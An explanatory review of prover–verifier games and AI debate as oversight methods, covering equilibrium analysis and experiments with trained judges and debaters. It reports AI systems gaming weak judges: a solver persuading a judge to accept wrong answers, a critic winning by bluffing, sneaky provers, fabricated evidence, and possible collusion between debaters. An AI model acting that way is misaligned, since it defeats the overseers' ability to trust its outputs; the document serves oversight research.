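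As before, half the programs have a bug. The verifier sees only the prover's message, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "bug", whether or not the program has one. The prover can send 1 only for a faulty program, 0 only for a correct one, and 2, a blank message, for either. Let a be the share of faulty programs for which it sends 1, and b the share of correct programs for which it sends 0. It sends 2 for the rest, so it babbles when a = b = 0.

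Let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of "bug" that the verifier gives after each message. Anil and colleagues use label smoothing, which keeps a network from becoming certain. Each time the verifier receives a message, it trains on the right answer and also, with a small weight λ, on both possible answers. Its best reply is then

q₁ = (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ),

q₀ = λ / (1 + 2λ),

q₂ = [1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)] / [(2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ)].

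With λ = 0.1, the verifier gives "bug" a probability of 92% after a 1 and 8% after a 0. Its reply to a blank depends on what share of blanks come from faulty programs. If a = b = 0.5, that share is half, so q₂ is 50%.

The prover's loss, added up over one faulty and one correct program, is

L = −a ln q₁ − b ln q₀ − (2 − a − b) ln q₂,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

### Two gradients with opposite signs

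Gradient training changes a and b in whichever direction lowers L. The verifier adapts to the prover in both of Anil and colleagues' theorems about this game, but the prover's gradient accounts for that adaptation in only one of them.

In Theorem 4 it doesn't. The verifier learns so much faster than the prover that it always reaches its best reply before the prover's next update, but the prover treats q₂ as a constant. The gradient for a is therefore

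ln q₂ − ln q₁,

which is ln(0.5/0.917) = −0.61 when a = b = 0.5. A negative gradient means that sending more proofs of bugs lowers the prover's loss, so it sends more. The gradient for b is ln q₂ − ln q₀ = +1.79, so the prover sends fewer proofs that programs are correct.

The same thing happens from other starting points. While a is below 1, some blanks come from faulty programs, so the prover gets more reward for a blank than for a 0, and b falls. While b is below 1, some blanks come from correct programs, so the prover gets more reward for a 1 than for a blank, and a rises until it reaches 1. Every blank then comes from a correct program, so the verifier treats blanks and 0s alike, and the prover can gain nothing more.

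In Theorem 5 the prover leads, so its gradient must include the effect of a on q₂. This adds the term

x = (1 − b) / [1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)],

which is 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 when a = b = 0.5. The full gradient is −0.606 + 0.833 = +0.227, so the prover now sends fewer proofs.

The sign also changes at all the other starting points. The gradient in Theorem 4 equals −ln(1 + x), so the gradient in Theorem 5 is x − ln(1 + x), which is positive for every x above zero. A similar calculation shows that the gradient for b is also positive. Both a and b therefore fall to zero, and the prover ends up babbling.

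The extra term measures how much the prover loses on blanks when it sends more proofs. If the prover sends proofs for one more percentage point of the faulty programs, it gains about 0.006 on those programs but loses about 0.008 on the remaining blanks.

Suppose a and b start at 0.5 and each update moves them by a tenth of their gradients. Without the extra term, the prover sends a proof for every faulty program after five updates, whereas with it the prover sends only blanks after 17. The prover's average loss per program starts at 0.99 and ends at 1.29 without the term and 0.69 with it.

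Ordinary training resembles the setting of Theorem 4, because the prover's gradient leaves out how the verifier's weights will change later. Some methods add a term for the other player's learning, such as Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which Hammond and Adam-Day discuss as a way to train a verifier that leads. In the erasure channel, giving the prover such a term would push it towards babbling.

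### Proofs that the prover never sends

Both theorems assume that the prover starts out sending every permitted message with positive probability. If it never sends a 1, the verifier gets no training on how to respond to one, and q₁ stays at its initial value. If q₁ starts at 30% and blanks get 50%, the prover has no reason to send a 1. Even if q₁ starts at 90%, a prover that learns only from messages it has sent will never learn that sending a 1 would work better.

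Blanks must also have a positive probability for correct programs. If b were exactly 1, every blank would come from a faulty program and would convince the verifier just as well as a 1, so the prover would have no reason to prefer real proofs.

Neural networks usually give every message some positive probability, but that probability may be too small to matter. Anil and colleagues' experiment had 16 possible messages and 2,000 examples per batch. An untrained prover that chose evenly among the permitted messages would send about 67 proofs of bugs per batch. By contrast, only one input out of 2^64 proves that a square-root program is faulty. A prover guessing at random would almost never find it, so the verifier would have almost no proofs to learn from.

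### The two experiments

For the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues used small neural networks and updated the verifier five times for each prover update. The verifier soon learned that a 0 meant the answer was "no", and it learned the rest of the protocol after about 400 iterations.

The second task, FindThePlus, is the search for a blue plus sign described earlier. Each 10-by-10-pixel image contained one plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier could see only parts of the image, so it relied on the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, to decide where to look.

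After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and tried to fool it, both by training the prover further against it and by optimising the messages directly. For comparison, they did the same to a verifier trained with a collaborative prover, which was rewarded when the verifier answered correctly.

| Test of the frozen verifier | Precision after prover–verifier training | Precision after collaborative training |
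|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, optimised prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimised prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Recall, the share of true claims that the verifier accepted, was 1.0 in every test, so the zeros can't be precision in the usual sense, the share of accepted claims that are true. If half the claims are true and the verifier accepts all of them, its precision is at least 0.5. The scores make sense as specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and the paper's text also uses that word.

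The collaborative verifiers accepted every false claim once the prover tried to fool them. In the erasure channel, for example, a collaborative pair can adopt message 5, one of the 14 blanks, as its signal for "bug". The verifier is then always right during training, but an adversarial prover can send 5 for a correct program.

Anil and colleagues describe several aids as helpful but not essential:

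- **More verifier updates.** The extra updates that helped keep the verifier from ignoring the prover weren't needed on the image task, where one update each worked as well and was faster.
- **Pretraining the prover.** They first trained the prover to solve the task itself, so that its first messages would probably contain something related to the answer. On the image task, 100 steps of this brought the prover to about 80% accuracy and made the later training considerably faster. Pretraining it until it stopped improving made the results worse. On the erasure channel, training the prover on the task made no difference.
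- **More prover updates later.** On the image task, once the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for 20 steps in a row, they gradually raised the number of prover updates per step to as many as 15. This sped up the move from a nearly robust protocol to a fully robust one.

The experiments show that joint training can reach an informative equilibrium, but not how often it does. Anil and colleagues stopped training on the erasure channel once the frozen verifier had perfect precision and recall, so the stopping rule partly explains the perfect scores. On the image task, they report the best of four runs with different random seeds. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they chose the point where it did best against optimised messages or proofs.

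### How often training gets stuck in other games

Two studies of Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender exaggerates, suggest that simple learners usually escape babbling. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the receiver always gives its best reply, and the sender, like the prover in Theorem 4, ignores how its messages in one state change the receiver's reply in others. If a babbling sender happens to send one message slightly more often in a particular state, the receiver's reply to that message moves towards that state, which rewards the sender for sending the message in that state again. All 1,000 of their simulations with shared interests escaped babbling this way. The sender also kept trying every message occasionally, so none fell out of use.

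In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let both players learn by trial and error at the same rate. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, with six possible states. Most runs ended at or very near a Nash equilibrium. At intermediate levels of bias, the messages carried about as much information as in the most or second most informative equilibrium. Babbling was the only equilibrium when the bias was above 0.3.

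Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender, the sender will keep adjusting to an outdated receiver, and communication could collapse into babbling. This is another reason to update the verifier more often than the prover.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* states that an informative protocol won't survive training unless it is an equilibrium. But Calvano and colleagues' simulations with a biased sender showed that training need not end in babbling when no informative protocol is stable.

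Neural networks can fail to learn to communicate even when they share the same reward. In one of Eccles and colleagues' games, a speaker and a listener each saw a picture of a different digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and both earned a reward if the listener named the sum of the digits. Without the separate incentives for speakers and listeners described earlier, the players did not learn to use the symbols in any of 50 runs, and the listener was right 10% of the time, as it would be by guessing the speaker's digit. The listener's incentive alone led to useful communication in 88% of runs, the speaker's alone in 98%, and both together in 100%.

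Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each player could gain from the channel, given the other's current behavior. Without the incentives, both potential gains stayed low throughout training. When they rewarded the listener for reacting, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed, so rewarding the listener alone was enough to break the deadlock. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener didn't help in any of 50 runs.

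One likely reason for the difference is that Condorelli and Furlan's receiver only had to learn a reply to each of six messages, while Eccles and colleagues' listener also had to learn to recognise its own digit and add it to the speaker's. The verifier in an oversight game has a similar problem, because it usually has to combine the message with what it already sees.

The form of the conversation also matters. Hammond and Adam-Day trained provers and verifiers to decide whether two small graphs had the same structure, and compared the results with those from a prover sending random messages. When the verifier could ask questions, it learned to answer almost perfectly. It could pick a random node in one graph and check whether the prover could find a matching node in the other. The prover's messages didn't help in Anil and colleagues' one-message format, where the verifier can't ask anything.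 They also didn't help in debate or with two cooperating provers, where Hammond and Adam-Day think this questioning method is harder to learn.

### How to tell whether the verifier uses the messages

A verifier's accuracy during training can be misleading. Suppose a prover happens to write longer messages about faulty square-root programs, and the verifier learns to answer "bug" whenever a message is long. The verifier is then always right without checking anything. Anil and colleagues call this kind of accidental cue a "tell", as in poker.

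The next table compares this verifier with one that ignores the messages and one that runs the input it receives. As before, 30 of every 100 programs are faulty, and a verifier without messages is right 70% of the time. Shuffling means giving the verifier a message the prover wrote about a different program.

| Verifier's rule | Accuracy in training | With shuffled messages | Frozen, against an optimised prover |
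|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no bug" | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Answer "bug" if the message is long | 100% | 58% | 30% |
| Run the input | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Shuffling the messages across programs identifies the verifier that ignores them, because its accuracy doesn't change. It can't distinguish the other two verifiers, because it disconnects both the tell (message length) and the proof (a failing input) from the program. Only optimising the prover distinguishes them, because the prover learns to write long messages about every program but can't find a failing input for a correct one.

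The verifier must stay frozen during this test, because it could otherwise learn to adapt to the new messages. Anil and colleagues treat the test as a check on whether the verifier's strategy belongs to a verifier-first equilibrium. Training the prover further tests the case where the prover moves before seeing the problem, and optimising each message separately tests the case where it moves afterwards.

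Specificity alone would be a poor measure of success in these tests, because a verifier that always answers "no bug" would get a perfect score. The high recall in Anil and colleagues' experiments shows that their verifiers weren't ignoring the prover.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) recommends making the no-message comparison by training a second set of agents from scratch without messages, rather than deleting the messages after training. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so deleting the messages might lower accuracy even if they contained nothing useful. In an oversight game, the comparison would be a judge with the same training data and limits that never sees an argument.

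Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. They found positive signalling without positive listening when two agents played games with random payoffs and could exchange messages before each move. One agent's messages clearly indicated its next move, but changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent's move in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

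Throughout training, they then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The messages that agents tried to send still indicated their next moves just as well, because each agent used the same network layers to choose its moves and its messages. With separate networks, the connection between messages and moves almost disappeared. Messages that match the truth are therefore not evidence that a judge is using them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, likewise notes that a receiver may ignore messages however informative they are.

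Researchers can test listening directly by changing a message and watching what the receiver does. In another of Eccles and colleagues' games, one agent could see treasure at the end of a tunnel and another could reach it. When the experimenters replaced the messages with a constant signal for one tunnel, the second agent reached that tunnel in about 36 steps, instead of 101 in a typical successful run. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a subtler test, which replaces one fact known to the sender with a false one and checks whether the receiver's answer follows it.

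Such a result would be a success between partners, but it could be a warning sign in a judge. A good verifier should change its answer to "no bug" if someone replaces a failing input with one on which the program works, but it should keep its answer if someone adds a false claim that the program fails.

A message can also affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate these effects for language models that send each other internal activations instead of text. Let A be the receiver's accuracy with the real message, A_other its accuracy with a message about a different problem, and A_none its accuracy with no message. Then

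A − A_none = (A_other − A_none) + (A − A_other).

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of the usual kind, and the second is the effect of that message being about the right problem. These effects are −12 and +42 percentage points for the verifier that looks at length, and 0 and +30 for the one that runs inputs. In one of Zhang and Emu's tests on school mathematics, messages lowered accuracy by 1 point overall, with a loss of 6.17 points from receiving any message and a gain of 5.17 from its content. In a test on harder problems, messages raised accuracy by 15 points, and messages about other problems still raised it by 8.33.

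Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a message to itself, using as much computation as the sender. This tests whether the receiver needed another model's help or only more computation. If a judge gained as much from its own notes as from a debate, it would not need the debaters.

None of these tests can prove that a verifier is sound. Anil and colleagues point out that the verifier may accept false proofs that their optimisers couldn't find. A more capable prover might find them.

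## What have experiments with language models found?

In a small game, researchers can identify an equilibrium by calculating every player's best reply. With language models, they can usually see only that the scores have stopped changing. If the messages are useless at that point, the game may have reached an uninformative equilibrium, but the models may also have learned nothing, or the debaters may be misleading a judge that can't adapt. Knowing whether the judge was learning and what it could check helps researchers tell these cases apart.

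### Judges trained on true answers

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained a judge alongside debaters, starting all of them from versions of Claude 2. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Two copies of the debater argued for different answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge couldn't see the passage, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations matched it. Debaters received a higher reward the more strongly the judge preferred their answer, and the judge was trained to predict the correct answer.

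Radhakrishnan trained a second judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments, which is the comparison Lowe and colleagues recommend. The table gives both judges' accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Judge that sees only the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The gap grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points, so the judge was learning to make better use of the arguments, not to ignore them. Stronger debaters didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate, so the improvement came mainly from the judge. However, the judge already benefited from the arguments before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge that starts out ignoring its debaters would learn to use their arguments.

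Kirchner and colleagues started each round's verifier from the same weights. Only the training data changed, and it included solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. If a verifier learned to ignore solutions in one round, that behavior therefore couldn't carry over to the next.

In one test, they gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem and checked whether the one it scored highest was right. This would have exposed a verifier that ignored what it read, because it would pick a right solution only half the time. Verifiers from later rounds picked right solutions more often than those from earlier rounds.

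Later verifiers were also harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers to attack them, using three rewards. When the verifier's pretraining used a hundredth as much computation as the prover's, after the first round none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier pretrained with a thousandth as much computation as the prover remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round.

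The verifiers may have relied partly on style in the early rounds. By the end of the first round, a very small model could tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's almost perfectly, which suggests that the two differed in obvious ways. In the last round, the small model did little better than chance. Under another reward, which prioritized the assigned role over persuasion, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifiers didn't steadily become more robust. When styles differ like this, they do indicate whether a solution is right, but only because of how developers assigned the roles, so that information would be lost outside the game.

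Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles, in which the prover earned only the verifier's score. This prover is like the sender who always wants acceptance, except that the verifier can check some of the mathematics. In each round, the prover was trained until less than 20% of its answers were right, and the next verifier was then trained on the prover's solutions, labelled for correctness. The prover generally took longer to fall below 20% in later rounds. Retraining a judge on correctness labels can thus make it more robust even when the prover has no direct incentive to be right. Human contractors judged the later solutions no more accurately than the earlier ones, but that part of the study had design flaws.

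*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* also retrained its verifier each round on labelled solutions. The solver and translators started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver's accuracy was 57.0% and the faithful translator's was 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in the ordinary game.

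These percentages don't show whether the verifier learned to check anything, because a faithful translation is as accurate as the solver either way. The sneaky translator provides better evidence, because it needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions. The ordinary prover's low score is also hard to interpret. The paper acknowledges that the score may be low partly because this prover had no chance to reason privately before writing its solution.

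### A reported collapse

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that their agents either exploit weaknesses in the estimator or "collapse into non-informative equilibria". They used the prover–estimator protocol to train both players on QuALITY questions, starting from the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The prover proposed subclaims, the estimator rated them, and then a larger, fixed commercial model judged the last subclaim. The estimator acted as a learned judge because the prover's reward depended partly on the estimator's mistakes. It could read the passage and trained after every batch of debates to match the larger model's verdicts.

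The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run, its estimates were near 50% at every level of the debate. An estimator might give such estimates in a babbling equilibrium because it had learned that the prover's messages were worthless. A small model might also give them without having learned anything, if it couldn't follow a passage of several thousand words.

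The prover appears not to have learned. Guan and Hou found that its distance from its starting policy barely changed during training. Its average reward was mostly negative, and they suggest that a frozen prover would have behaved much the same. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it received at most 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

Both players also had little to learn from, because the prover's subclaims often had nothing to do with the original claim and the larger model's verdicts were noisy. Even so, 50% wasn't the best possible reply to irrelevant subclaims, because an estimator able to understand the passage could have checked the subclaims against it.

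Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not only a result of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and poor supervision of the subclaims among its likely causes, and they note that their system failed to learn even without an adversary. Their results show that a guarantee about equilibria helps little if training doesn't get near an equilibrium, but the results don't establish that training reached a babbling equilibrium.

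For future work, they suggest training the estimator on a fixed, cleaned-up set of subclaims before it plays against a prover, which would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the estimator learned to judge those subclaims well and then drifted back to 50% during joint training, babbling would be a more convincing explanation.

### Debaters trained against a fixed judge

If a fixed judge makes good use of a check, its verdicts should improve as the debaters get better at the game. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found this improvement on QuALITY in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts and then kept it fixed as the judge. It couldn't read the story being debated, but it could see which quotations were genuine.

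Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates, without using the correct answers in training. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The judge hadn't changed, so the gain must have come from the debaters' messages. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent didn't make the judge more accurate. However, when the judge saw two such one-sided arguments together, its accuracy rose most of the way to the level reached with debate. Much of the benefit of debate therefore came from seeing both sides' evidence rather than from rebuttals.

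Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a judge that could see the whole problem but had limited ability to check the reasoning. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. Alice wrote a solution and Bob criticised it. The judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) that was kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

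Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him. It peaked at 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues based Alice's reward on whether her answers were correct instead of on the judge's votes. Adding Bob therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weaker judge.

The more important difference came after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which would be zero if they were unrelated, also fell. With Bob, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

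Some of that stability may have come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate and trained Alice on only about half of each batch. They also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent in their statistics, which makes the difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is.

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. Once Bob objects to everything, the judge can learn only from the content of his objections, not from the fact that he objects. In the main experiment, the judge could still use some of that content. Bob often won by pointing out steps that Alice really had skipped, while his quibbles about a problem's wording rarely won him a majority of the votes.

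This balance depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, he won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she earns the same reward for a right answer as for a wrong one, just as she would if the judge ignored the debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may have left Bob too little room to explain subtle errors.

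Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts became less reliable, and Bob increasingly won by bluffing. Letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy nearly back to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

Another experiment shows how a fixed judge can discourage informative messages. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or responded too little to his messages to give him a clear incentive to convey the truth.

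Kenton and colleagues tested whether the players were still learning by matching each of them against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. A steady win rate wouldn't have shown this, because both players could have been improving at the same pace. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%, with no clear cycling. This would be expected near a local equilibrium, but learning could also have stalled. The test compared versions only 5% of training apart, so it can't rule out a very different strategy that would do better.

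Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work on easier mathematics problems, where a critic learned to win with spurious objections while the solver's accuracy continued to rise. These two findings are compatible because verdicts that are often wrong can still provide a useful training signal. Suppose 80% of Alice's solutions are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct only 35% of the time, compared with 80% if it accepted everything. But a right solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so Alice has a reason to improve.

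### Debates without training

Other studies prompt existing models to debate without training them. They can show whether a judge benefits from a particular set of arguments, but they don't test an equilibrium, because neither side has adjusted its strategy to the other.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and criticised it, and the weaker model judged it. The critic could agree with the solution, and the judge could see the problem and check the critic's claims. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three of the five pairs, this score was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when the judge heard only from the proposer, largely because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

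Debate had no measurable effect on the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. The ability to check solutions is of little use to a judge that behaves this way, even before anyone trains the debaters to exploit it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal on the same project, extends the findings to mathematics and concludes that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

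Chen and colleagues tested competitive debate on RealMistake, a collection of language-model answers to be checked for errors. The judge could see the answer and the task's requirements. For four of six pairs of models, debate scored 14 to 45 F2 points below the stronger model working alone. Perfectly combining the two models' separate judgments would have removed 18% to 77% of the errors, depending on the pair and the task, so the models had complementary knowledge that the debates failed to convey.

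F2 gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms, so it can fall much further than accuracy when a judge becomes more reluctant to report errors. Suppose 50 of 100 answers contain errors. A judge that finds 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms has an F2 of 80 and an accuracy of 80%. If it later finds only 20 and raises 5 false alarms, its F2 falls to 44 and its accuracy to 65%.

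Chen and colleagues found fabricated evidence and overconfident claims in the debates, which they consider consistent with an unfavourable equilibrium. But the models were following instructions to defend opposite sides and had no chance to learn which arguments worked. In a babbling equilibrium, a judge that gives its best reply does as well as it would without the debate, so a large loss suggests the judge believed misleading messages. Their theorem also compares the same judge with and without debate, whereas in the experiment the stronger model working alone wasn't necessarily the one that judged the debate. Some of the loss may therefore come from using a weaker judge.

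*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared human and model judges on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims. The judges weren't trained and had no special tool for verifying the arguments, so they relied on what they knew and whether the arguments made sense. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When only one model argued, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

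The human judges started below 50% on questions with two options. If debate had only made them unsure enough to answer at random, their accuracy would also have risen, by about 9 points. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, and with only about 100 people per experiment, their score of 57.6% after debate isn't clearly above chance, although the improvement over their first answers was statistically significant. Results for model judges varied, with GPT-5.2 gaining accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently losing some.

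### Does a pretrained start keep messages meaningful?

Agents that learn to communicate from scratch begin with arbitrary signals, but a language model has already learned what "this program has a bug" means and may be more likely to write that sentence when it is true. Developers also often penalise a model for drifting from its starting policy during training. This starting point and the penalty might together prevent babbling.

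Let π₀ be the prover's starting policy, which gives each message m a probability π₀(m) for the program at hand. The trained policy is π, and r(m) is the reward the judge gives for m. With a drift penalty of strength β, the prover maximises

E[r(m)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The best policy is

π(m) ∝ π₀(m)·exp(r(m)/β).

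If the judge ignores the messages, r(m) is the same for all of them and the exponential cancels out, so for any β above zero the prover's only best reply is its starting policy. If the messages it sends under that policy would improve the judge's verdicts, the judge does better by reading them, so babbling isn't an equilibrium.

However, the judge's verdicts may still be no better than they would be without messages. Suppose a prover that always wants its reports accepted starts out reporting a bug in 80% of faulty programs and 20% of correct ones. As before, 30 programs in 100 are faulty and the judge can't check anything. A judge that believed every report would be right 80% of the time, but training would then push the prover to report more bugs. If an acceptance is worth 1, the equilibria are as follows.

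| Penalty strength β | Faulty programs reported | Correct programs reported | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strong for any change | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 87% | 29% | 76% |
| 1.06 or less | 91% | 39% | 70% |

Below about 1.06, only half of the reports are true, and the judge accepts just enough of them to keep the prover from reporting more. The judge's accuracy is 70%, the same as if it had read nothing. The small penalty for lying had a similar effect. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* used a β of 0.001. At that value, the judge in this example would accept only about one bug report in 1,000.

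A penalty for drifting from the starting model is more useful when the judge can check what the prover sends. Suppose the starting model sends a failing input for 5% of faulty programs. If the judge ignores these inputs, the penalty keeps the prover sending them at that rate, which gives a learned judge examples to learn from. Once the judge starts running the inputs, the prover has a reason to send more. But if the starting model almost never finds a failing input, the penalty preserves almost no examples for the judge to learn from.

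Jacob and colleagues deliberately used such a penalty in the consensus game, which they introduced in 2023. A generator receives a random instruction to answer a question correctly or incorrectly. A discriminator reads the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received, and both earn a reward if the guess is right. With this reward alone, babbling is an equilibrium. The players could also agree on an arbitrary code, such as always using a false answer to mean "correct".

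To avoid uninformative equilibria, Jacob and colleagues penalised both players for departing from a pretrained model's initial judgments. They then searched for an equilibrium without changing the model's weights, and used it to rank possible answers. The penalty ties the meaning of "correct" to the model's initial judgments, so if the model gives a false answer high probability, the players can agree on that answer. The two players also share a goal, unlike a judge and a debater that is rewarded for winning.

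Later training experiments suggest that small penalties for drift don't keep language meaningful when the reward favours something else. Kirchner and colleagues used the same small penalty in all their runs. One prover, trained only to get right answers, eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions that still ended in the right answer. Another, trained with a very small verifier, filled its solutions with empty, repetitive phrases. Arnesen and colleagues also penalised drift, yet in one sample debate their fully trained debater repeated a sentence fragment dozens of times.

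Guan and Hou's prover, by contrast, stayed close to its starting policy, but that policy produced incoherent subclaims, so staying close to it had little value. More specialised preparation isn't always necessary, though. Kirchner and colleagues' game developed in much the same way when they started from a model without extra training in mathematics.

Training can also remove good and bad behaviors that a model starts with. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training against the judge overrode the instruction and brought Alice's peak accuracy close to its usual level. The same kind of training overrode the instruction for Bob to confirm correct solutions.

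The starting point may still influence which equilibrium training reaches. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They argue that debate training should begin with models that aren't yet inclined to collude, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes before collusion can develop.
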